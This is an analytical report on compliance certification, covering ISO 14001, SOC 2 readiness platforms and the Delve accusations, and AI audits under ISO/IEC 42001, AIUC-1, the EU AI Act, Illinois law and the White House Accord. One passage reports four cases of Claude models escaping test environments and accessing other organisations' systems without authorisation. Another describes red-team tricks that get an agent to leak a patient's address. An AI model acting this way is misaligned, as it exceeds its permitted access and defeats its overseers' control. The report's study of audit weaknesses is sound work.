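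Other work supports the general pattern. In a survey of all American holders of ISO 14001 certificates, Yin and Schmeidler (2009), in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, found that facilities implemented the standard very differently and that this affected their results. Among 328 certified firms in Australia and New Zealand, substantive implementation brought wider and stronger benefits than symbolic implementation. But firms' satisfaction with their certificates depended on economic and marketing benefits, not on environmental ones. A firm whose certificate wins contracts may therefore be satisfied with a system that does nothing for the environment, and has no obvious reason to improve it. Top management was committed under both kinds of implementation, so an auditor can't use that commitment to tell which kind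 a firm has.

### Forty-five firms in a depression

In *What Drives Substantive Versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, Iatridis and Kesidou (2018) look more closely at the weaker certificate holders. After the 2008 financial crisis, they interviewed managers at 45 small and medium-sized certified manufacturers around Athens. They asked about each part of the standard's required cycle of planning, carrying out the plan, checking the results and correcting faults. A firm's implementation counted as substantive only if the firm answered every question positively and produced documents to prove it.

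Sixteen firms met this test. The other 65% had all passed their external audits but had implemented the standard only symbolically. They had environmental policies and objectives, but some kept no data on what they had done to meet the objectives, and they tended to update their documents just before the audit. One manager said they had to adopt the standard "to play the game the market requires".

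Most interviewees said they got certified so they could bid for public projects, which many saw as their main chance of surviving the crisis. They also thought the government could not check whether they followed the standard. The number of certificates in Greece more than doubled during the crisis, from 455 in 2009 to 1,025 in 2013.

The pressure affected firms differently. Some of the 16 substantive firms treated the crisis as an opportunity. Iatridis and Kesidou link substantive implementation to firms' own reasons for wanting the system, such as cutting costs or competing abroad. An exporter whose foreign customers distrusted Greek companies, for example, needed to repair its reputation.

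The 65% figure can't be applied to certificate holders in general. These were small firms from one region of a country in a severe depression, and auditors from the certification bodies had encouraged them to take part. The test was strict, since one missing document could lead to a firm being classed as symbolic. It may also have been too lenient in places, because the interviewers asked for the kinds of records that external auditors see, and a firm that had prepared well for its audit could presumably produce them again. Iatridis and Kesidou did not measure pollution, so their study shows how firms used the standard but not how much harm the symbolic ones did.

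### Customers who check

Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how fully to comply. Their choice depended on their customers' preferences, how closely customers monitored them, the penalties they expected from customers, and their own capabilities.

Certificates are usually meant to help buyers who can't easily check suppliers themselves. In King and colleagues' American data, plants were more likely to certify when their potential buyers were far away or abroad, and so would find checking hard. But if Christmann and Taylor are right, suppliers follow the standard best when customers do check. Demand for certificates would then be highest where they are least likely to show that a supplier follows the standard.

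Demand from car makers may have led suppliers to certify without changing their practices. Ford, General Motors and Toyota had all announced that they would prefer certified facilities. King and colleagues found that plants selling to car makers were much more likely to certify, but found no evidence that those plants were more likely to have a working environmental management system. It was easier for car makers to require a certificate from every supplier than to find out what each one did with it.

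Customers who monitor closely may also choose better suppliers to begin with, which could explain part of what Christmann and Taylor found. Still, a hospital that plans to ask its supplier for incident figures every quarter should probably say so before the supplier prepares for its audit, so that the supplier knows a written procedure alone won't be enough.

### What an average can hide

The average performance of certificate holders is useful to someone who deals with many of them. An insurer covering 400 certified suppliers benefits if certification reduces errors on average, even if 150 of the suppliers don't improve. The average is less useful to a hospital that uses only one supplier. If 60 in 100 certified suppliers have cut their errors by 30% and the other 40 haven't cut theirs, the average reduction is 18%, but the hospital has a two in five chance of picking a supplier that hasn't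 improved.

The clean air data suggest that performance can be very uneven. Facilities in Potoski and Prakash's sample were out of compliance 11.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 29.9 percentage points. Because each facility's figure must lie between 0% and 100%, the spread can be this wide only if most facilities were almost never out of compliance and a small minority were out almost all the time. The estimated reduction of four weeks a year may have come mostly from a few bad plants that reformed, in which case a neighbour could infer little from it about the plants that didn't.

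The weakest certificate holders matter most where a single failure could do great harm. A regulator of frontier AI developers oversees only a handful of companies. Knowing that certified developers are safer on average would do little to reassure the regulator if one of them documented a safety process but didn't follow it.

### Why preparation doesn't appear in the figures

None of these studies measures the effect of audit preparation. Their databases record whether and when a plant got its certificate, but not whether it hired a consultant, bought templates or coached its staff. The consultant studies covered those practices but did not measure performance in this way.

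The quality of a plant's implementation doesn't reliably show whether it rehearsed for the audit. A plant with a poor system may have started honestly and then neglected it, while one with an excellent system may still drill its staff before the auditor arrives. Even a diligent plant may see no benefit if the practices it follows don't produce the intended results.

The usual before-and-after comparison also undercounts improvements made during preparation. Suppose the supplier spends 2026 getting its engineers to report incidents, halves the number of invented medications by December and receives its certificate in January 2027. A researcher who compares 2026 with 2027 will credit certification with only part of the improvement, because much of it happened in 2026. King and colleagues' test has the same weakness, because they examined whether plants with a certificate in one year did better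 in the next, after accounting for how they were already performing. Preparation may have done more good than these studies show.

It may also have done less, if the improvement faded before anyone measured it. Comparing monthly figures like Barla's with the dates of each audit could help to separate the possibilities. An improvement that began months before the audit and lasted would suggest remediation, while one that appeared the week before and vanished the week after would suggest staging. If the figures didn't change, the plant may have rehearsed, or it may already have been doing everything properly, and a researcher would need a record of how it prepared to tell which.

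## What happened when software took over preparation for SOC 2 reports

Researchers who studied certified factories could not see how each factory had prepared. Companies that want a SOC 2 report now do much of their preparation in software, which records what they did. The reports are also long enough to compare with one another. In 2026 an anonymous group of customers published an analysis of almost 500 reports, and the accountants' professional body told its reviewers to start making similar comparisons.

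### What the accountant examines

System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports date from 2011 and cover the controls that companies such as cloud providers and payroll processors have over their customers' data, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026). A control can be a rule, such as requiring a second engineer to approve every change, or a mechanism, such as encryption. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for the reports, and a licensed accounting firm examines the controls and signs the opinion.

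The accountant judges these controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The security firm Tevora explains that security is the foundation of a SOC 2 examination and that a company can add the other categories to suit its services and customers. The hospital should check which categories its supplier chose. A report on security alone covers who can access patients' records. Processing integrity covers whether the software handles those records correctly, but even there the accountant assesses controls and doesn't count how many medications the software invents.

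The criteria come with more concrete "points of focus". Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* lists some that the AICPA revised in 2022. For example, companies should keep an inventory of their hardware, cut off remote employees' access as soon as they leave, and make sure nobody approves or tests their own changes. A company's controls don't have to address every point, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. The company and its auditor have to determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria. A small company can therefore have simpler controls than a bank, but somebody has to work out what that company needs.

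Control Institute's *Auditor's Opinion* distinguishes two types of report. In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed at one date. In a Type II report, the opinion also covers whether they operated effectively over a period. Suppose the supplier promises that engineers who leave lose access to patients' records the same day. For Type I, the accountant checks that the supplier has a workable procedure. For Type II, she can take the list of engineers who left between January and June and look up when each one lost access. A procedure that nobody follows could satisfy a Type I examination but should fail a Type II. Neither type certifies that the company is free from breaches.

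### Why software companies want one

Underhill (2026) reports in *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* that large buyers increasingly rely on SOC 2 audits to evaluate suppliers' security. Firms that sell help with SOC 2 use this in their advertising. Constantin (2026) describes in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals* how one such firm, Scytale, sent a truck with an LED screen through New York Tech Week in June 2026. The company's message to start-ups was that a prospective customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report and they didn't have one.

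Buyers may do little with a SOC 2 report once they get it. The chief executive of Coverbase, himself a vendor, writes in the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights that after a supplier hands over the report, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on". Meyer and Rowan expected similar behavior from outsiders who want a file they can defend. If buyers read only the auditor's opinion, suppliers also have little reason to pay for a more thorough examination, because a report full of standard phrases will win the same contract as one with thoughtful tests.

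### From sign-up to audit

A readiness platform is software that prepares a company for such an audit. The start-up Delve describes the usual sequence of steps in *Response to Misleading Claims*, which it published to answer accusations of fraud. The customers who accused Delve, writing as DeepDelver (2026), describe the same product in much more detail in *Delve*.

The hospital's supplier would start with a fixed set of controls and some policy templates. One template might be a policy that managers review everyone's access rights each quarter. The supplier can adopt it with a click, but security improves only if the managers then do the reviews.

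Employees also get tasks, which at DeepDelver's company included a background check, security training and screenshots of laptop settings, and took each person about two hours. Some of this work is remediation even if nobody cares about it. An engineer who turns on disk encryption only to clear a task from her list still protects the data if she loses the laptop.

Next, the supplier connects its systems to the platform, which pulls the evidence into a dashboard that both the supplier and the accountant can see. Without such a tool, the supplier might send the accountant dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. This is probably the step most likely to improve security, because the software may reveal, for example, that an engineer who left in March can still open patients' records, and somebody can then close the account.

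The tasks that need the most thought include risk assessment, incident exercises and board meetings. The platform may offer drafts for these too. A draft can help a young company notice risks it had overlooked, but it won't show that this supplier's software misreads abbreviations in scanned notes.

Finally, an auditor examines the evidence. Most of the newer platforms are not accounting firms and can't sign an opinion, so some refer customers to a network of firms that can. Thoropass has its own accounting firm, which assigns an auditor on the first day. YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile, contrasts this with the older process, in which the auditor often arrived at the end and rejected half the evidence. Learning early what the auditor will accept saves everyone work, but it also lets the company prepare for that auditor from start to finish.

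ISO's impartiality rule would make it hard for a certification body to sell both preparation software and certification, at least if the software's help counted as consultancy. SOC 2 falls under the accountants' own code, which leaves more to the accountant's judgement.

### What the accountants warned about

In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA publishes, reported that dozens of vendors were promising "compliance" within weeks or even hours. SOC 2 examiners never use that word, because they give an opinion on controls. The accountants in the article worried that a few firms with few examiners could be signing very large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said any five reports from such a firm would be identical apart from the client's logo.

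The article urges accountants to resist pressure to cut their hours, set internal benchmarks for a thorough examination and explain its cost to clients. It advises those who accept referrals to watch for unrealistic deadlines and for platforms that promise clients a favourable result. It also warns that a rushed examiner may rely too much on asking the client questions and accepting the answers, the method that most favours a rehearsed client.

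Everyone quoted in the article works for a firm that competes with the cheap providers, and one of them, Sean Linton, mentions "intense fee pressures". The article contains no figures on how many reports are poor. The warning is still plausible, because they describe the tools as quicker and more efficient but complain about how vendors market them and how some auditors use them.

The April article, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, covers contracts between auditors and platforms. It lists terms that may threaten an auditor's independence or objectivity:

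- The auditor depends on one platform for a large share of its clients.
- The platform sets the deadline, or has a right to sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client.
- The platform sells the audit as part of a package and fixes the auditor's fee.
- The auditor has to pay the platform for access to evidence.
- A promise not to disparage the platform keeps the auditor from telling the client about a problem.

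The auditor has to identify such threats, judge whether they are significant and apply safeguards. If the safeguards don't work, it should decline or end the engagement or the business arrangement. The auditor must set its own fee. It also remains responsible for what a platform says on its behalf, so it can be in breach of the code if a vendor advertises a 100% pass rate.

An audit firm that depends on a platform can lose more by giving a bad opinion than one that depends only on its clients, the arrangement Dogui's interviewees defended. Suppose a firm examines 400 companies a year at $5,000 each, and 300 of them come through one platform. If the firm gives one client a bad opinion and that client leaves, it loses $5,000. If the platform dislikes the opinion and sends its customers elsewhere, the firm loses $1.5 million. The usual argument that no single client matters much to an auditor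 doesn't address this risk, which exists even if none of the 300 clients puts any pressure on the firm.

In May, the AICPA issued an alert to peer reviewers, the outside accountants who inspect samples of accounting firms' work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the alert says that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Reviewers should ask how the firm uses platforms, whether its timelines are reasonable and whether it adapts its work to each client. If the risk looks high, they may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports.

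If reviewers find that a firm used identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across clients because it did not respond to each client's risks, the work is "nonconforming", meaning it materially broke professional standards. The firm may then have to change how it controls quality or let an outsider review its finished work. AICPA staff also planned to contact the people leading such firms' scheduled peer reviews from 1 June.

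Comparing reports helps because a template report can look reasonable to a buyer who sees only one. But the comparison detects weak audits rather than weak companies, since a supplier with excellent security can have a lazy auditor. It may also become easier to evade, because a language model can reword 500 reports overnight so that no two share a sentence. A reviewer would then have to look for identical samples and tests in differently worded reports.

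### The accusations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after leaving the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It went through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, reached a valuation of $300 million and says it has more than 1,700 customers. In March 2026, a group called DeepDelver accused Delve of faking compliance. The group said its members worked at several Delve customers and began comparing notes after being told by email that a Google spreadsheet had exposed Delve's audit reports.

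*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a summary by the security research firm IANS, describes claims that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical boilerplate, down to the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were reportedly identical in all 259 Type II reports, including a sentence with a missing word. DeepDelver also alleged that conclusions were written before the observation periods ended, and that reports marked controls as effective when evidence was missing.

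In DeepDelver's account of using the platform, the price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 when DeepDelver's company threatened to go to a competitor. The company could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any work, and the page included tests that were never carried out. The platform offered ten default risks, three ready-made security incidents and minutes for board meetings. DeepDelver admits that the company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because revising them would have taken a week. If this is true, some customers knew that their audit preparation misrepresented their practices, even if they didn't know about other problems.

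Delve denied the accusations on 20 March, according to the magazine Inc. Delve says it issues no reports, and that independent auditors test the controls and write the final opinions. Customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve attributes the similar wording to standard controls, and says its prepared policies and minutes are starting points for customers to edit. But it acknowledges providing a draft report before the auditors finish their work.

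In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and said that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. Delve was removing some firms from its auditor network, offering free repeat audits and halting any automation that touched the auditors' work. Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences and stolen data to run a smear campaign. That could be true, but it wouldn't make the leaked reports any less genuine. Delve's remedies are what one might expect from a company with a serious quality problem, but they don't amount to an admission of fraud.

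*Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), published in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reported that Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory by 9 April. Kocalar described this as parting ways. An accelerator can drop a company for many reasons, and neither its decision nor an anonymous post is as authoritative as a finding by a court or an accountancy board.

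Some of Delve's customers had to respond within hours. Scape published *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) on the day it learned of the accusations. It said that its security controls existed independently of Delve and that the doubt was about whether anyone had verified them properly. This may well be right, but Scape's own customers would have had to take its word for it, and a SOC 2 report is supposed to make that unnecessary.

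### Templates, dependence and fabrication

The Delve accusations combine problems that can occur separately and have different remedies.

A template can weaken judgement even when everyone is honest and the auditor has no financial tie to the platform. Suppose a payroll company and the hospital's supplier both accept the same ten default risks. All ten may be real, but nobody at the supplier has asked what could go wrong with discharge letters, and an auditor who works from the same list won't ask either.

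Commercial dependence affects how an auditor reports the problems it finds. An auditor may describe a serious fault as a minor one because the platform that referred the client also referred 299 others. This can happen even if the auditor writes an original report for every client, so comparing the wording of reports would not reveal it. Detecting it would require knowing where the firm's clients come from and how often the firm reports exceptions for clients referred by a platform, compared with similar clients that came on their own.

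A platform's draft board minutes serve as a template when the customer's directors meet, discuss security and edit the draft to match what they said. The same text becomes false evidence if the customer accepts it unchanged without holding a meeting. The platform may have made this very easy, but it was the customer who made the draft a record.

If the leaked documents are genuine, the count of 493 reports is strong evidence of templates but much weaker evidence of fabrication. Accountants often use standard wording for their opinions, so some repetition is normal even in careful work. A shared missing word suggests a common source and shows that nobody proofread it. The claim that conclusions were ready before the observation period ended is more damaging, because nobody can truthfully report in April that a control operated effectively until June. File histories could test this claim if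 they showed whether the auditor later checked the draft and could have changed it.

### Whether automation makes staging harder

Vendors told the Journal of Accountancy that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. A stronger argument for the tools is that they can collect evidence all year, and good behaviour is harder to stage for a year than for a few days.

Suppose a setting at the supplier leaves patients' records exposed on 40 days of the year. A screenshot from a day the supplier picks will show nothing wrong. An auditor who checks 25 days at random still has about a 5% chance of missing the problem. Software that checks every day will record every exposure, and if it alerts an engineer on the first day, the engineer may prevent the other 39. Daily checks can therefore improve security and make the audit more informative.

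Automated checking works for things a computer can read, such as encryption, access rights and missing patches. Software can confirm that a risk assessment exists and that somebody approved it, but it is much worse at detecting whether anybody thought about it. A company may also shift its effort towards whatever the software checks, as Koretz's teachers shifted lessons towards what the test covered. The software only checks the systems that somebody has chosen to connect. If the supplier leaves out the old server where it keeps scanned notes, the platform can report every day that all connected systems are fine without ever checking that server.

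DeepDelver and Delve disagree about how much of this work Delve's product did. DeepDelver says most of its integrations were just places to upload screenshots, which are no harder to stage than before. Delve says it supports more than 120 automated integrations and subservices, and Kaushik mentions over 600 automated tests. An auditor could settle the question for any one client by picking a control and a day and asking to see the raw record.

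Cheaper preparation also affects which companies apply. A platform that saves money by pulling logs automatically benefits a sound company at least as much as an unsound one, because the sound company has good logs to pull. But if the savings come from accepting ready-made documents, the unsound company benefits more, since it avoids the cost of building the controls the documents describe. This removes the cost difference between sound and unsound companies that, in Spence's terms, made the signal informative.

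### New criteria

In late October 2026 the AICPA proposed an update of the trust services criteria and invited comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Before the draft came out, the accounting firm KPMG expected the update to streamline the criteria and cover newer technologies such as AI.

New criteria would make existing templates outdated, which might briefly force companies to think for themselves. But platforms could write new templates much faster than the teachers Koretz studied got used to a new test. The criteria also concern what controls should achieve, so revising them would not by itself change how auditors get clients.

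### How far this applies to AI safety

The SOC 2 experience applies most directly to ordinary AI suppliers such as the hospital's, which are often young companies with a contract waiting and can buy help from the same platforms. According to YesPress, Thoropass covers more than 30 frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, and lets customers reuse evidence collected for one framework in another. Reuse makes sense for a log of who opened which records. But a risk assessment written about data theft probably won't mention invented medications. A supplier that reuses it for an AI certificate could show the auditor a genuine document that leaves out the hospital's main concern.

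Type II reports can be useful to AI buyers because the accountant examines a whole period. If a supplier replaces its model three times in six months, the accountant can check whether the supplier tested each new version before releasing it and what the supplier did when a version failed.

Unlike typical SOC 2 clients, frontier developers are few, and their safety claims concern different models and safeguards, so nobody could sell the same template to hundreds of them. Reviewers would also struggle to find five audits similar enough to compare. But auditors could depend on their clients even more than they do in SOC 2, because an auditor with four possible clients can't easily risk annoying one of them.

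This kind of preparation carries over best to the security part of AI safety. Software can record every day which employees have the access rights to copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. But no setting shows whether the model would evade human control, so software can't record that in the same way. A year of complete access logs would give a developer good evidence about who could have taken the model, but an outsider could learn almost nothing from them about how the model behaves.

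## What AI certificates and audits attest to now

Several organisations have built checks specifically for AI. A software supplier can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or add tests of its AI agents to a SOC 2 report. If it sells certain systems in the European Union, it must also follow a procedure set by EU law. A new Illinois law will require annual audits of large frontier developers, and six big companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by the end of 2026.

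### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its auditors

For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an auditor does a full review of how a company manages its AI, then a shorter one each year. Customers see the certificate but not the auditor's findings. The standard came out in 2023, but the rules for its auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, came out only in July 2025. ISO (2025) describes them as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certification bodies.

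Under the final draft, which ISO (2025) prepared early that year, a certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. NABCB, the Indian accreditation body, repeats the clauses on conflicts of interest in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which it uses to review certification bodies' documents.

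The draft is less clear about trial inspections. A certification body may visit before the audit only to settle the scope and find out whether the client is ready. It may not do anything beforehand that takes the form of an audit, leads to advice, or justifies a shorter certification audit. A pre-assessment like BSI's has to satisfy both rules. A list of gaps shows the client whether it is ready, but compiling one looks a lot like auditing. Whether the pre-assessment counts as a readiness check or an audit, the client learns what to fix, but it can't get a shorter certification audit as a result.

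The draft's rules on competence may be more useful to the hospital. Audit teams need to know about AI methods, the relevant law and the client's industry, although no single auditor has to know all of it. The draft's examples of technical areas include natural language processing and healthcare, so a team that audits the hospital's supplier should know something about both. An auditor who understands how language models fail is more likely to ask the diligent review board why its checklist ignores abbreviations. However, each certification body decides how much its auditors must know about each area.

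The published standard (ISO, 2025) makes the rules on audit time binding. As at NSAI, the calculation starts from the number of people who work on AI, which is a reasonable measure of how much organisation there is to inspect but a poor measure of how much harm the software could do. Twelve people can run a system that drafts letters for 300 hospitals, and the adjustments for complexity and sensitivity would then have to add the audit time that the low headcount leaves out.

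The draft also requires certification bodies to have insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. The insurance covers damage from failures to meet organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001 but excludes product liability, so a hospital whose patient took an invented medication probably couldn't claim on it.

### One laboratory's certificate

Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes Claude, announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Schellman, the certification firm where Tamura works, issued it six months before ISO published the rules for AI auditors. Anthropic (2025) described the certificate as independent validation that it had implemented a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks.

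How much a certificate covers depends on its scope statement. ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025) says the statement should name the company's role (for example, whether it develops AI or only uses it) and the activities covered and their boundaries, and should refer to the list of controls the company has chosen. The client normally proposes the scope first. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, from the accounting firm Sensiba, guides clients through drafting the statement themselves, including which systems, departments and locations to include.

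Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the certificate's scope. It refers readers to the company's Trust Center, an online collection of compliance documents, for the certificate itself. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) adds a description of the standard and a date in October 2025. Anthropic also lists the certificate on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and sends users of its consumer products to a different page.

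Someone who reads only these pages can't tell whether the auditors looked at how Anthropic trains new models, how its researchers use them before release, or only how it runs the products it sells to businesses. This matters because some of the risks that worry people most arise before a model goes on sale. A business customer may only need the certificate to cover the commercial products, but a citizen who hears that a frontier developer has a certificate for responsible AI might assume it covers everything the developer does.

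Even a certificate with the widest possible scope would not cover results. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that by September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to manage such risks, which it can do conscientiously and still have incidents, so these cases don't show that Schellman was wrong to issue the certificate. Reporting them may be a sign that the management works. But the certificate was not evidence that Anthropic's models would stay inside their test environments.

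Ordinary vendors encourage the same misunderstanding. Anaplan, which sells business-planning software, contrasts vendors who say they are transparent and accountable with those whose audited system "actually proves those commitments". But a company sets its own objectives under the standard, so a vendor with modest objectives can get certified without being especially transparent.

### Tests of AI agents alongside SOC 2

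AIUC-1 is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's (AIUC) certification for AI agents, which are systems that take actions for a user, such as issuing a refund or changing a booking. It includes adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. Testers repeat these at least every quarter.

In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced that they would pair this certification with SOC 2 examinations. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. An accountant still examines the company's controls, and the technical tests cover the agent itself. Companies usually give SOC 2 reports to current and prospective customers, often under a confidentiality agreement, so the public may see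 little more than an announcement.

Quarterly tests suit products that change quickly. If a supplier releases a new version every month, quarterly tests can cover four of the year's twelve versions, while a yearly surveillance audit can cover one at most. The surveillance auditor would probably review the paperwork for that version without running the product.

The supplier can prepare for these tests too. Suppose testers in March trick the agent into revealing a patient's address by pretending to be a relative. By June, the supplier might have blocked only that trick, or it might have changed the agent to check who is asking before it reveals anything. If the testers repeat the March attack in June, both versions pass. If the supplier only blocked the trick, its pass is score inflation of the kind Koretz found in schools.

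The subject of the tests also matters. An agent that never reveals an address may still invent medications, and a review of "business risk" could reasonably give more weight to data leaks and unauthorised refunds than to errors in discharge letters. The hospital would have to ask for the list of tests to see what they covered.

An insurer has reason to want a strict test because it pays when an insured agent causes a loss, while a business that sells certification has reason to want its clients to pass. A company that does both has an incentive to be strict only to the extent that it loses money when a certified agent fails. A buyer could get some idea of that incentive by asking whether the supplier has insurance as well as the certificate, and for how much.

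### Two routes under EU law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment before a company sells a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets public benefits.

Providers can assess most systems of this kind themselves. The provider checks its quality-management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, and no outsider examines the system first. The public can see the mark and, for most such systems, an entry in an EU database, but not the technical documentation.

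On the second route, the provider goes to a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to do these assessments. The body examines the quality system and the documentation, and can ask for more evidence or tests. Its certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system. A company that sells facial recognition, for example, may choose between the two routes if it has followed the official European standards in full; otherwise it must use a notified body. AI in a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through the existing procedure for that product.

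On the first route, the supplier has no auditor to prepare for, so it has less reason to make its work look better than it is, but nobody checks that work unless a national authority later asks for the file. A notified body is an outside auditor that a supplier can prepare for. The Act bars notified bodies from consultancy that would conflict with their independence, much as ISO bars certification bodies.

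A supplier can also prepare by describing its product in a way that narrows the scope before any audit. Software that turns a patient's record into a discharge letter may well fall outside the high-risk category. If it also recommended a change of dose, it could count as a medical device, and probably one that needs outside approval. Since the classification depends largely on the purpose the supplier states, a supplier that wants to avoid review by a notified body can market its software as a writing aid and leave doctors to find its other uses themselves.

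Under the Act's 2024 text, the rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a supplier has to check the Act as amended. Neither assessment route leads to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and holding one doesn't exempt a supplier from the assessment.

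### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, a law that applies to large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first American state law to require annual independent audits of such companies, starting in 2028.

It is not obvious who will carry out the audits Illinois requires of AI developers. Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute requires an audit from a profession that doesn't exist. ISO/IEC 42001 began with an advantage here, because certification bodies and accreditors already working on other standards could adapt. Illinois has allowed about 18 months, which may be enough to train some auditors, but developers have the same 18 months to prepare and will know more about their own models by the end.

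A compulsory audit also changes what outsiders can learn from a pass. A voluntary certificate can be informative simply because unsound firms don't apply. Large developers covered by the Illinois law can't opt out, so taking part is not evidence that they are sound. The public can learn only from the audit itself, which makes a detailed report much more valuable than a statement that the company passed. Compulsion also removes a weakness of voluntary schemes, which is that the developer with the most to hide can decline to be audited.

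### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the result as continued self-regulation.

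Mascellino sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
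3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

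The accord came without dates. The administration's AI task force agreed some with the companies on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By the end of | What each company promised to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
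| January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its commitment by hiring an auditor on 30 December and not receive the first report until 2028.

Oddly, each company also hires its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor will presumably use. The auditor may well help write them, since it will be there and know the subject. It would then be assessing its own work, which ISO tries to prevent in certification. If the company writes the standards alone, it can set a minimum that it already meets and will not need to prepare.

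The external auditor's job may have changed between September and December. In the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement that the companies will form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model would require continuous access to it, while an auditor could assess controls by visiting once a year and reading records. The White House wording may just be loose, but a company that wanted the cheaper job could cite the accord.

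The auditors' reports go to the board committee. Outsiders will see them only if the company or the auditor publishes something.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

Avani Desai (2026), the chief executive of Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord has a serious gap because it calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. In her example, a developer hires a firm that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and writes a favourable report. If the firm helped design the controls, or if the main risks fell outside the scope, customers could trust the report much more than it warrants.

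Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties and methods, and outside review of their work. Her company, Schellman, would benefit from such rules. It sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and already works under similar requirements in its other audits. A nonprofit that is very good at testing models but has never applied for accreditation might struggle to meet them. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each know things the other doesn't, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. She also warns against making assessments too expensive for small developers.

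A second auditor has made a similar case. In the commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues for rules that would protect the public and keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. He is open about the commercial interest. Careful auditors lose business when clients can shop for lenient ones, and the public is worse off as a result, so the auditors' interest and the public's largely coincide here.

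*Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Human Resources Director, also notes that the accord names no auditors and isn't legally binding.

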